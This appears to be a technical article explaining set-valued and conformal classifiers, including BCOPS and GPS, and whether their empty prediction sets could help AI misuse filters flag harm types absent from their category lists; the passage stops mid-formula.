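# Set-valued classifiers with an anomaly option, and whether they could detect unseen harm types in AI misuse filters

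## Misuse filters and the harms their category lists leave out

A misuse filter is a classifier that screens prompts to an AI system, the system's replies, or posts on a platform, and blocks some of them or sends them for review. It usually works from a list of harm categories, which are named types of prohibited content such as fraud or self-harm. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples of those categories. They have no examples of a harm that nobody has noticed yet, so nobody has designed how the filter handles one.

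Set-valued classifiers, a family of statistical methods, might help misuse filters detect new kinds of harm. They return every category an input could plausibly belong to, whereas an ordinary classifier picks just one. Some versions return no categories when the input resembles none of them, and a filter could treat that empty result as a warning.

### What a filter does with its list

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that developers can call from their own software. Its 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subcategories for more serious forms such as threats or sexual content involving minors. For each text or image, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. Developers can use the results to filter content, send a request to a reviewer or act against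 an account. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions. The service has no separate output for harmful content that falls outside the 13 categories.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses a different list. It compared 33 filters and general-purpose language models from 17 developers across 11 harm categories: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), cyber, harm to minors, harmful manipulation, hate speech, illegal activities, integrity and quality, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, and sexual content. It also included a benign category for legitimate everyday requests. The best system on prompts caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. This is a strong result, but the test excluded borderline cases by design, and every harmful prompt came from one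 of the 11 categories, so the figure doesn't measure how well the system detects other kinds of harm.

One of the 11 headings, "Illegal activities", is a catch-all that covers trafficking, financial crimes and any other unlawful acts that the other headings miss. But a classifier trained on examples learns the heading from the examples its developer collected, so the broad wording does little to help it detect a crime unlike all of them. A large language model that works from the written rule may do better. The catch-all also excludes harmful conduct that breaks no law.

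Category lists grow over time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, first circulated in 2022) described an early version of OpenAI's service. That version had five top-level categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and predicted eight labels, the five categories plus the most severe forms of three of them. None of these covered advice on how to commit a crime. Today's documentation gives "how to shoplift" as an example of the illicit category, so the earlier list had no category for a request for shoplifting tips. Markov, Zhang and colleagues encouraged later users to add and update categories.

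The team's data collection also shows how a gap in the category list can persist. Of the traffic they sampled at random, 96.57% was safe, so they looked for better ways to find the rare harmful examples. One method picked messages that scored high in some category, and another picked messages with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Both methods depend on scores for the existing categories, so a harm outside the list would have reached the human labellers mainly through random sampling, which the team continued. A labeller with no category for that harm would presumably have marked it safe.

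In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed 174 categories in 17 published lists and benchmarks, including OpenAI's, and found none that covers a child telling a chatbot that somebody is hurting them. Child abuse appears often, but always as content a model must not produce or a request a user must not make. Of the 144 definitions clear enough to code, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation, and none of those 15 covers harm by another person. Egal and Taskin also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 replies included the open follow-up question that child-interviewing practice recommends. The child is not misusing the chatbot, so the example shows a missing category rather than a failure to catch an offender. How a system responds to an unlisted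 case also matters, because, as Egal and Taskin point out, a system that recognised the disclosure and then suppressed the message would make things worse.

### A harm with no heading

An invented example is easier to reason with than a real one, because people can dispute whether an existing category already covers a real case. In this example, called the ghost message, a user pastes a dead man's old texts into a chatbot and asks it to write a new one in his voice. The user plans to send it to the man's widow, who has not asked for it. The message is affectionate, contains no threat or request for money, and does not pretend that he is alive. The example assumes that such messages cause enough distress for a platform to want to stop them, and that the filter's training data contain no requests of this kind.

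Many ordinary classifiers spread a total probability of one across the categories they know, leaving none for inputs from outside those categories. Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) explain in *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification* that the classifier still maps such an input onto the known categories, although they are inadequate to represent it. A request for a ghost message might be scored as 85% benign, 10% harassment and 5% everything else (the numbers are made up), and the filter would let it through. If the user adds the widow's address, privacy may become the top category, and the request would then go to a queue of doxxing cases. Both labels are wrong, and nothing in the output alerts the operator.

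A classifier can also assign a high probability to an input unlike anything it was trained on. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, trained a logistic regression model to separate two clusters of points, with an extremely low error rate. They then gave it points far from both clusters, and it assigned most of them to one of its two classes with high confidence. Its probabilities depended on where a point lay relative to the boundary between the classes, and a point can be far to one side of that boundary without being near any of the training data. Text classifiers have the same problem. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, give the example of news stories about COVID-19, which began only after the outbreak in December 2019. A topic classifier trained before then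 on a fixed list of topics would have assigned these stories to one of its old topics.

OpenAI's design avoids the forced choice but has much the same result. The early model that Markov and colleagues described had a separate output for each of its eight labels, and the scores did not have to sum to one, so all of them could be low. A ghost message that scores low on every label passes without a flag, just as a request for a cake recipe does. Because this kind of filter already treats "no category matched" as "permitted", the absence of a match cannot also serve as a warning. It can carry information about new harms only if permitted traffic becomes a category of its own, with its own examples. This category is the benign class, and from here on it counts as one of the categories the classifier knows.

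Researchers call the general problem open-set recognition. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, define it as accurately classifying inputs from classes the classifier has seen while also dealing effectively with inputs from classes it has not seen. Bhavaraju and colleagues trace its mathematical foundation to work on image recognition in 2013, and most of the research since has been on images. Costache and colleagues found comparatively little on text. They divide the total risk into errors on known classes and the chance of assigning an unknown input to a known class. The central difficulty, they explain, is that developers can't measure the second part because they have, by definition, no examples of the unknown. This makes it hard to choose a cut-off below which the classifier should answer "unknown".

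### Three things people call new

People who run filters complain of "new harms" in at least three senses, and open-set recognition addresses only one of them.

The ghost message is a novel class of harm, meaning one that occurs in use but had no examples in training or in the data used to set the filter's thresholds. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this kind of change semantic shift, because the set of classes has changed. They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their members look different, for instance because of a change in style or domain.

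A new wording of a known harm is a form of covariate shift. Hate speech has many examples because its vocabulary changes quickly; "gammon", a cut of ham, became a political insult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) took 341 sentences, replaced one word in each with a recently coined word of the same meaning, and checked whether 20 language models still gave the sentence the same label. Six of the models changed their answer more than 10% of the time. OpenAI's moderation service, in the version tested, never changed its answer, but only because it gave every sentence the same label. When a filter mislabels a message because it contains a new slur, the right output is still "hate speech", a known category. If a set-valued classifier returned an empty set for that message, a reviewer might well welcome the result, but it would count statistically as an error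 because the set would omit the true label.

A filter's policy can change while the content it screens stays the same. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the platform RedNotes and sorted them into four levels of risk. After a policy change, 10,000 of the same posts received a different label. Image filters have this problem too. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which presents a benchmark and a method, compares filters and describes Llama Guard, Meta's widely used filter, as having 14 fixed categories. An operator can exempt a category, but structural changes require retraining. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing models often recognise risky content without reliably following the changed rule. An alarm for unusual inputs does not help here, because the posts resemble the training data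 as closely as before. The labels have to change instead, and Lu and colleagues change them by editing a library of past cases.

A newly prohibited harm may already be in the classifier's training data. Suppose that a few people had asked for ghost messages before anyone objected, and that the developer had trained the benign class on ordinary traffic. Those requests would be among the benign examples, and the classifier would have learned to treat them as permitted. If the platform later prohibited ghost messages, the classifier would be unlikely to return an empty set for them, however good the method. A harm is a novel class only if its examples are missing from every category, including the benign class, and that condition is hard to meet when a filter is trained on a large sample of past traffic.

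### Several labels, or none

A set-valued classifier outputs a prediction set, which contains every known category that the classifier does not rule out for an input. Most inputs should get a set with one category. A question about how many sleeping pills are too many could come from a careful relative or from somebody in danger, so its set should contain both "benign" and "self-harm". The ghost message should ideally get an empty set, meaning that the classifier rules out every known category.

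Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, note that many earlier set-valued methods could not give this last answer and would have had to place an input from a new class in an existing one. Wang and Qiao drop the usual requirement that every possible input must fall under at least one category, which lets a classifier separate two kinds of doubt. It returns several labels when an input is ambiguous, resembling more than one known class, and no label when the input is an anomaly that resembles none of them. A single confidence score tends to blur the two, and a review team would want them separate because they call for different decisions. The reviewer of the sleeping pills message chooses between two existing headings, while the reviewer of the ghost message has to decide whether the list needs another heading or the message is merely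 odd. Corrupted text or a harmless request in a rare dialect could also produce an empty set, so the flag shows only that an input is unfamiliar, and somebody still has to judge whether it is harmful.

Each category has a threshold that determines how unfamiliar an input must be before the classifier drops that category from the input's set. The developer sets these thresholds using a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples held back from training. Because the classifier has not learned from these examples, its scores on them give a fair estimate of how it will score new ones. The developer can therefore set each threshold so that only a small, chosen share of the category's own examples would lose their label.

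Generalizing from the calibration set to future inputs requires an assumption called exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as the condition that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new input leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Loosely, if someone mixed a new fraud prompt in with the fraud prompts in the calibration set, no statistical pattern would reveal which one had arrived last. The assumption is plausible when the new prompt and the calibration prompts come from the same stream of traffic over a short period, but much less so when fraudsters change their methods or study the filter.

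Anyone who would put such a classifier in front of an AI system faces two questions. The first is how often it would assign the empty set to a new harm (the detection rate). The second is what, if anything, the mathematics guarantees about that rate before the harm appears. These questions need separate answers because a filter might catch most ghost messages without any guarantee that it would. It might also let every ghost message through as benign despite having a sound guarantee for fraud and self-harm.

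## How one acceptance region per category yields a set or nothing

A set-valued classifier gives every known category its own acceptance region, meaning the inputs for which the classifier keeps that category. If A_k is the region for category k, the prediction set for an input x is

C(x) = {k : x in A_k}

The classifier checks an input against each region one at a time. An input inside several regions gets several labels, and an input outside every region gets the empty set.

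A developer could make the regions so large that every input gets every label, or so small that nearly everything gets the empty set. The usual way to fix their size is to choose an error level α and require class-conditional coverage. For every known category k,

P(k in C(X) | Y = k) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a random input and Y is its true category. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of fraud prompts must have "fraud" in their prediction sets, at least 95% of benign prompts must have "benign", and so on down the list. The error level also limits false anomaly flags. An empty set omits the true label, so at most 5% of any known category's members can receive one.

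The error level can differ between categories. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a spam filter, where marking a wanted email as spam usually does much more harm than letting spam through.

### Why an overall average is not enough

A weaker requirement, total coverage, is that P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α across all traffic. Total coverage is the average of the class-conditional coverages, weighted by how common each category is. On the random traffic that OpenAI's moderation team sampled, a filter that returned "benign" for every input would detect no harm but still have total coverage of 96.57%, above a 95% target.

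*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows that the problem persists even with the best possible classifier. In its example, two classes follow overlapping bell curves, and one class produces 95% of the data. As total coverage varies, the predicted set almost always includes the correct label for points from the common class, but can omit it much of the time for points from the rare class.

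Vovk measured the effect on a public collection of 4,601 emails, using eight random splits and an error level of 5%. With one threshold for all messages, the classifier dropped the true label for 3.64% of wanted email and 9.06% of spam, on average. With a separate threshold for each class, the figures were 5.10% and 5.15%. The gap between classes can be far wider when there are many of them. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports 89.8% total coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against a target of 90%. The prediction sets included the true label for 99.2% of flamingos and 50.8% of water jugs.

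New categories can also push total coverage below its target. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the shortfall can be as large as the probability that the next label is new, because no set made of old labels can contain a new one. They add a "joker" to the list of labels to stand for all those not yet seen. A set can then mean "fraud or something new", which the empty set cannot express. Class-conditional coverage avoids the shortfall, but only because it applies to known categories.

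### The smallest sets that meet the target

Many different regions satisfy class-conditional coverage, so a developer needs a reason to prefer some of them. Sadinle and colleagues choose the regions that make the prediction sets as small as possible on average:

minimise E|C(X)| subject to P(k in C(X) | Y = k) ≥ 1 − α for every k

The average set size equals the sum, over categories, of the probability that an input falls in that category's region. Each term involves only one region, so the problem can be solved separately for each category. For fraud, the task is to find a region that contains 95% of fraud prompts and as little of the overall traffic as possible.

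A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the solution. Start with the inputs for which the ratio p(x | fraud) / p(x) is highest, meaning those that are much more common among fraud prompts than in traffic generally. Keep adding inputs in descending order of this ratio until the region holds 95% of fraud. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the probability p(fraud | x) divided by the overall share of fraud, which is a constant. Ordering inputs by the ratio is therefore the same as ordering them by the probability that an ideal classifier would give to fraud, and the best region is

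A_k = {x : p(k | x) ≥ t_k}

with the threshold t_k set so that the region contains exactly 1 − α of category k.

Empty sets are a side effect of keeping the average set small. Each region is only as large as its own target requires, because extending it into the space between regions would add labels to empty sets and raise the average size. In a simulated example with three classes, Sadinle and colleagues found a gap between the regions at an error level of 0.2, a smaller gap at 0.1, and none at 0.05, where the regions overlapped more.

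Sadinle and colleagues treat these gaps mainly as a defect, although they mention anomalies as one possible cause. They offer two repairs. One fills each gap with the answer of an ordinary classifier. The other lowers the thresholds step by step until they sum to one or less. This closes every gap because the probabilities p(k | x) sum to one, so they cannot all be below their thresholds.

### Making the gap mean "unfamiliar"

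*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) points out that regions based on p(k | x) put the gaps in the wrong place, which makes them poor warnings if left open. All the probabilities can fall below their thresholds only if none of them is high, which happens when the classifier spreads probability across known categories. Such an input should get several labels rather than none.

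A classifier that relies on p(y | x) may give one confident label to an input unlike any of its training data, as in Guan and Tibshirani's two-cluster experiment. Suppose two categories are equally common, and a strange input has a density of 10⁻⁹ under benign and 10⁻¹² under fraud. The input is very untypical of both, but its density is a thousand times higher under benign, so p(benign | x) is about 0.999 and the input gets the single label "benign". Dividing by p(x) in Bayes' rule removes the information that inputs like this almost never occur.

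Vovk's spam filter had this limitation. Its score for spam was the estimated log-odds that a message was spam, and its score for wanted email was the same number with the sign reversed. A message got an empty set when both scores were too low, which could happen only if the log-odds were in a middle range. The 0.33% of messages that got an empty set were therefore borderline between spam and wanted email, and a new kind of message with extreme log-odds would have received one confident label. Some methods also produce empty sets by chance. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) describes an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities of three classes to be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and aims for exactly 50% coverage. Always returning the top class would give 60% coverage, so the classifier returns the empty set one time in six.

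Hechtlinger and colleagues use the density p(x | k) instead, which measures how typical the input is of category k without comparing it to the other categories:

A_k = {x : p(x | k) ≥ t_k}

These are called density-level regions. Densities don't have to sum to one across categories, so they can all be low together, and the strange input in the example above would fall outside both regions. In terms of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the change replaces overall traffic with plain volume. The fraud region is now the one that holds 95% of fraud prompts in the least space, whether or not any known traffic occupies that space. (Two later methods, BCOPS and GPS, use unlabelled traffic to shape the regions.)

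Hechtlinger and colleagues tried this on ImageNet. They used a neural network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers and estimated a separate density for each of the 1,000 categories. Densities are hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but the method only has to rank inputs correctly from more to less typical. Picking the category with the highest density was correct for 72.1% of images, compared with 79% for the network itself.

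They then tested images from outside the 1,000 categories. All 100 images of random noise got the empty set at an error level of 0.01. All 11 Jackson Pollock paintings got it at an error level of 0.5, although an ordinary classifier gave seven of them labels such as "ant" or "poncho" with a probability above 0.5. A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got the empty set once the error level reached 0.55. ImageNet has no boxing category, and the ordinary classifier's first choice was volleyball.

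The boxing photograph is the nearest of these to a ghost message, because it is a sensible input that shares many features with known categories. It is only one image, but it got the empty set only at an error level where more than half of ordinary images lose their true label. No filter could run at such a level, since even at 0.5 about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet images got the empty set. The noise result shows that the method easily catches gross anomalies, which is less than a misuse filter needs.

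Each density-level region depends only on its own category's examples, so a developer whose list keeps changing can add or remove a category without retraining the others. But the method ignores what distinguishes one category from another. A fraud region drawn without reference to benign prompts may take in many requests that merely mention banks. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest a compromise that subtracts some of the other categories' densities from each category's own.

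### Setting each threshold by rank

Nobody knows the true densities or probabilities, and a threshold based on poor estimates could miss its coverage target badly. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed, solves this problem by using ranks. For class-conditional coverage, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes splitting the data by class and then running the method within each class. This version has four steps.

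1. Train a score for each category on one part of the data. A higher score means that an input looks more typical of the category. The score can be an estimated density, a classifier's probability or anything else.
2. Compute that score for the n_k examples of category k in the calibration set.
3. Compute the same score for the new input, and count how many of the n_k examples score as low or lower.
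4. Calculate p_k = (1 + that count) / (n_k + 1), and keep category k if p_k is greater than α.

The number p_k is a p-value for the hypothesis that the input belongs to category k. A small value means that few known members of the category are as atypical as the new input.

To prove coverage, suppose the new input is a fraud prompt and the calibration set has 99 others. Under exchangeability, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places from lowest to highest. If it takes place r, then r − 1 of the calibration examples score lower, and p_k = r/100. The classifier drops the fraud label only if p_k is 0.05 or less, which means the score is in one of the five lowest places, and the chance of that is 5 in 100.

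For any calibration size, the chance of dropping the true label is α(n_k + 1), rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n_k + 1. This chance is never more than α, and it is below α by less than 1/(n_k + 1). Ties can only raise coverage, because counting equal scores as "as low" raises p_k and makes the classifier more likely to keep the label.

The argument requires exchangeability only among members of the same category. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, 2025) states the assumption in this form. The score must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration examples, but it need not be a good one. A developer could score fraud prompts by their length and still get 95% coverage, but the fraud region would then contain most other traffic of similar length, and few inputs would get the empty set.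 Good coverage is therefore no evidence that a filter can recognise anything unfamiliar, since the detection rate depends on the quality of the score.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter has three known categories and receives a request for a ghost message. The error level is 0.05, and the figures are invented.

| Category | Calibration examples | Scoring as low or lower | p_k | Keep the label? |
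|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 199 | 5 | 6/200 = 0.03 | No |
| Fraud | 99 | 1 | 2/100 = 0.02 | No |
| Self-harm | 19 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | No |

No p-value is greater than 0.05, so the prediction set is empty and the request goes to a reviewer as an anomaly.

If the developer has one fewer self-harm example, leaving 18, the smallest possible p_k for self-harm becomes 1/19, or about 0.053, which is greater than 0.05. The classifier then attaches the self-harm label to every input, including the ghost message, a cake recipe and a string of random characters. Since no prediction set is ever empty, the classifier can never flag an anomaly, however many benign and fraud examples the developer has. A coverage test would not reveal the fault, because self-harm prompts now keep their label 100% of the time.

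The minimum follows directly. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n_k + 1), and the classifier can drop the label only if this is no greater than α. That requires

n_k ≥ 1/α − 1

An error level of 5% needs at least 19 calibration examples in every category, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999. If all categories share one error level α, the rarest category limits how far an operator can lower it to reduce false alarms. Setting a higher level for the rare category alone would help. At 10%, self-harm would need only 9 examples, but up to a tenth of self-harm prompts could then be left without that label.

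With the minimum of 19 examples, the classifier drops the self-harm label only for inputs that score lower than all 19, so one mislabelled example can mean the flag almost never fires. A cake recipe mislabelled as self-harm, for instance, may score so low that hardly any input falls below it.

### How far coverage can stray

The 95% figure is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. The thresholds set by any one calibration set may give higher or lower coverage. Vovk worked out how much the coverage varies, and Ding and colleagues give the result that, if no scores are tied, the realised coverage of category k follows a Beta(m, n_k + 1 − m) distribution, where m is (n_k + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.

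For the 19 self-harm examples, true coverage follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, and the chance that it is below 90% is about 13.5%. Coverage falls below 90% only if none of the 19 examples comes from the least typical tenth of self-harm prompts, and the chance of that is 0.9^19. With 99 examples, the chance of coverage below 90% drops to about 2.5%.

A developer may prefer a guarantee about the particular calibration set in use. Vovk also gives an exact condition for this, under which a developer needs at least 59 examples of a category to be 95% confident that its realised coverage is at least 95%. For general use, he recommends at least about 100 examples for a typical category, and Ding and colleagues likewise suggest calibrating classes separately when even the rarest has at least 100. A filter with a dozen categories could probably meet that standard for most of them. The exceptions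 would be recently added categories and those whose examples are hard to collect or store, such as sexual content involving minors.

### Pooling rare categories

Calibrating each category separately can produce very large sets when many categories are rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tested this on photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a coverage target of 90%. With one shared threshold, the sets contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species the set included the correct label less than half the time. With a separate threshold for each species, no species had coverage that low, but the average set contained 780 species. Most of those labels were included only because their species had too few examples for the classifier ever to exclude them.

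One remedy is to pool similar categories. The 2023 method of Ding and colleagues uses part of the calibration data to cluster categories with similar score distributions, then uses the rest to set one threshold per cluster. On ImageNet, with about 10 calibration examples per category, this cut the average set from 354 labels under separate calibration to 2.5. It also cut the categories' average miss from their 90% target from 7.7 percentage points to 4.9.

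Pooling weakens the guarantee, because it now applies to the cluster rather than to each category. Suppose that fraud makes up 90% of a cluster and self-harm 10%. If 99% of fraud prompts keep their label but only 59% of self-harm prompts do, the cluster still has 95% coverage. Ding and colleagues prove that each category's coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two categories in the cluster. But a developer needs many examples to estimate ε, and a shortage of examples was the reason for pooling. Categories too rare to place in any cluster go into a "null" cluster, which uses the threshold for all the data combined and so guarantees only total coverage.

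If a rare category keeps its own threshold, its coverage is guaranteed, but it may stop the anomaly flag from ever firing. Pooling makes the threshold finite, so empty sets are possible again, but the rare category loses its own guarantee. Hechtlinger and colleagues mention the blunter option of leaving very small categories out of every prediction set, which also restores the flag but gives the omitted categories zero coverage.

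Later methods have not removed the trade-off. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that clustering and a rival method based on label ranks only approximate class-conditional coverage, and that both still split up scarce calibration data. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) use the classifier's internal weights to predict thresholds even for categories with no calibration examples. On ImageNet, this raised the coverage of the worst such category by about 6 percentage points, but the method guarantees only total coverage. It would not help with a novel class, because the classifier had learned all of these categories in training and has no weights for categories it doesn't know.

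Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per category, they could not demonstrate an improvement in worst-category coverage, even with thresholds chosen using the test answers. A developer who pools self-harm with fraud because there are only 18 self-harm examples would therefore need to find many more to learn whether the pooling had done any damage.

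## Using unlabelled traffic to tighten the acceptance regions

A density-level region does not account for what distinguishes one category from another, and a region based on p(k | x) can give a confident label to an input unlike anything in training. The traffic that a misuse filter receives every day could help reduce both faults. Most of it is unlabelled, but if people have started to request ghost messages, it contains some of those requests.

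Guan and Tibshirani designed BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets) to use such data. Wang and Qiao followed it with GPS (Generalized Prediction Set), and published a journal version in 2023 as *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes*. In most of the published tests, both methods detect many more novel inputs than density estimation does, but the novel class in those tests was already common in the unlabelled data.

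### A mixture with an unknown part

Write f_k(x) for the density p(x | k) of category k. Guan and Tibshirani model the density of the traffic in use as

f_test(x) = π₁f₁(x) + … + π_K f_K(x) + ε e(x)

where π_k is the share of traffic from known category k, ε is the share from a novel class, and e(x) is the density of that class. The shares sum to one. On an invented day, the traffic might be 95% benign, 3% fraud, 1% self-harm and 1% ghost messages. The developer knows none of these shares and has no labelled ghost messages, but does have a large sample from the whole mixture.

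The shares of the known categories can differ from those in the training data, so the share of fraud prompts could double without violating the model's assumptions. Each f_k has to stay the same, which means that fraud prompts in use must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Any change that new proportions cannot explain goes into ε e(x), and this would include a new wording of an old fraud.

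The mixture affects which regions are best. Sadinle and colleagues made prediction sets as small as possible on average, but an average has to be taken over some population of inputs. Guan and Tibshirani make that choice explicit by minimising

∫ |C(x)| μ(x) dx

subject to class-conditional coverage, where the weight μ(x) sets the cost of a label at x. By the same Neyman–Pearson argument as before, the best region for category k contains the inputs with the highest f_k(x)/μ(x). A constant weight gives density-level regions. If μ is the density of the training data, the ordering is the same as for p(k | x). BCOPS uses f_test, which makes labels expensive wherever current traffic is dense, including places where the training data had nothing. This choice also minimises the average number of wrong labels per input in use.

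### How BCOPS estimates the ratio

Estimating f_k and f_test separately would be hard with many features. BCOPS instead relies on the fact that a classifier trained to tell two samples apart learns the ratio of their densities. For each category, such as fraud, it works as follows.

1. Randomly split the labelled fraud examples into halves A and B, and do the same with the unlabelled traffic.
2. Train an ordinary two-class classifier on half A to tell fraud examples from traffic, and train another on half B.
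3. Score each traffic item in half B with the classifier from half A, and rank it against the scores that this classifier gives to the labelled fraud examples in half B. Do the reverse for items in half A.
4. Keep the fraud label unless the item ranks among the lowest few, as set by the error level α.

The prediction set contains every category that remains after step 4. If the two samples are equally large, an ideal classifier in step 2 gives the score f_k/(f_k + f_test), which ranks inputs in the same order as f_k/f_test. This works without first removing the fraud from the traffic, because f_k/f_test reaches its maximum of 1/π_k where the traffic is all fraud and falls where other inputs are mixed in.

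Swapping the halves lets every labelled example serve for both training and calibration, while no classifier ranks examples it was trained on. The rank argument therefore applies, so each category has coverage of at least 1 − α at any sample size. The published cut-off is slightly more conservative than the rule p_k > α. At an error level of 5%, it can drop a label only if each half has at least 39 labelled examples of the category, or 78 in all.

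Guan and Tibshirani compared the three weights in a simulation with ten features. Two known classes differed only in the first feature, and a novel class, which made up a third of the test data, was shifted in the second. All three methods had coverage of 94% to 97%. Regions based on the training ratio detected 20% of the novel inputs, because the second feature did not help separate the known classes. Density-level regions detected 46% but gave only 57% of known inputs a single correct label. BCOPS detected 84% and gave 95% of known inputs a single correct label. It could learn that the second feature mattered because much of the unlabelled data was unusual in that feature.

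BCOPS, as published, trains on the same batch of traffic for which it produces prediction sets. A live filter has to judge each prompt as it arrives, so its operator would probably train on last week's traffic and apply the result today. Coverage for fraud would hold even if last week's traffic was unrepresentative or an attacker had poisoned it, because the coverage guarantee applies to any score fixed in advance. Detection has no such guarantee, since if the first ghost messages arrived this morning, last week's traffic contains none, and BCOPS can again only compare known categories with one another.

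### Digits, network attacks and an estimated detection rate

Guan and Tibshirani also tested BCOPS on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained it on the digits 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten, so roughly four in ten test images were novel. BCOPS did best on the unseen digits, and density-level regions did worst. Regions based on the training ratio did slightly better than BCOPS on the known digits. They also did fairly well on the unseen ones, which suggests that features distinguishing a 3 from a 5 also help to recognise a 7 as novel.

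Their second test, which is closer to misuse filtering, used records of network connections from a 1999 intrusion-detection contest. The known classes were normal connections and two kinds of attack, smurf and neptune. All other attacks appeared only in the test data, where they made up about 3.5% of connections. An ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified more than half of these unseen attacks as normal. BCOPS gave the empty set to 8,581 of the 8,753 unseen attacks, or 98.0% (the paper's text gives 97.3%), and to only 142 of the 242,635 connections from known classes.

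This is an impressive result on a security problem, but 3.5% of the test data still gave the classifier thousands of unseen attacks to learn from, and it had 116 measurements of each connection. Requests for ghost messages may differ less clearly from ordinary requests for help with writing than these attacks did from other connections.

Guan and Tibshirani chose the 0.05% error level in this test using an estimate of the detection rate that needs no labelled outliers. The estimate compares the number of empty sets in the traffic with the number expected from known categories. Suppose 100,000 items include an estimated 96,000 from known categories, and 2% of known items normally get the empty set. Known categories should then produce 1,920 empty sets. If the filter returns 4,720, the other 2,800 presumably came from the 4,000 novel items, and the detection rate is about 70%.

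To estimate how many items belong to known categories, the method finds a region for each category where its members are dense and assumes that novel inputs never fall there. The share of traffic in each region gives one equation per category, and together these equations determine the π_k. Ghost messages that read like ordinary condolence notes would break this assumption, and the method would count them as benign. The estimate also becomes useless when novel inputs are rare. With ten ghost messages in 100,000 items, known categories would still produce about 2,000 empty sets, and that number would typically vary by about 45 by chance.

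### GPS draws the boundary directly

BCOPS learns a ratio across the whole range of inputs and then uses it to find a boundary. GPS looks for the boundary from the start. For category k, it seeks a function h_k whose acceptance region is the set of inputs with h_k(x) ≥ 0, and it chooses the function by solving

minimise the share of unlabelled traffic with h_k(x) ≥ 0

subject to at most a share α of the labelled category k examples having h_k(x) < 0

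With 1,000 labelled fraud prompts and an error level (γ in Wang and Qiao) of 5%, the acceptance region for fraud may leave out up to 50 of them. If 10,000 unlabelled items include 300 fraud prompts, the region should contain about 285 of those and as few other items as possible. A developer with many harm categories can solve the problems for all of them in parallel.

These shares change in jumps as an item crosses the boundary, which makes them hard to optimise. GPS replaces them with hinge losses, which change gradually. The loss is max(0, 1 + h_k(x)) for an unlabelled item and max(0, 1 − h_k(x)) for a labelled example. A labelled fraud prompt has a loss of 0 when h_k is at least 1, a loss of 1 on the boundary, and a loss of 2 when h_k = −1. The loss is never smaller than the error it replaces, so if the average loss on the labelled examples is 0.05, at most 5% of them are outside the region.

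The function itself uses a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The solution has the form

h_k(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) − Σ b_j K(x, x_j) − ρ_k

where the first sum runs over labelled examples of category k, the second runs over unlabelled traffic, and the weights a_i and b_j are never negative. An input scores well if it is close to labelled fraud and badly if it is close to traffic that the optimiser has tried to exclude. GPS also rewards a large ρ_k, which shrinks the region. Far from all the data both sums are close to zero, so h_k is about −ρ_k, and the input falls outside the region as long as ρ_k is positive. This gives GPS some defence against very strange inputs even if the traffic contains nothing like them. A variant with feature selection also learns a weight for each feature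 and pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

### How much the two guarantees promise

The coverage guarantee for BCOPS is exact in the sense that it holds for 100 labelled examples as well as for a million. The guarantee for GPS itself has a margin that shrinks slowly with the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the draw of the data,

expected loss on category k ≤ average loss on its n_k labelled examples + r(ζ)/√n_k

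With the hinge loss and a Gaussian kernel, the constants in Wang and Qiao's 2022 version give

r(ζ) = (√2 s + 2)(2 + 3√(2 ln(2/ζ)))

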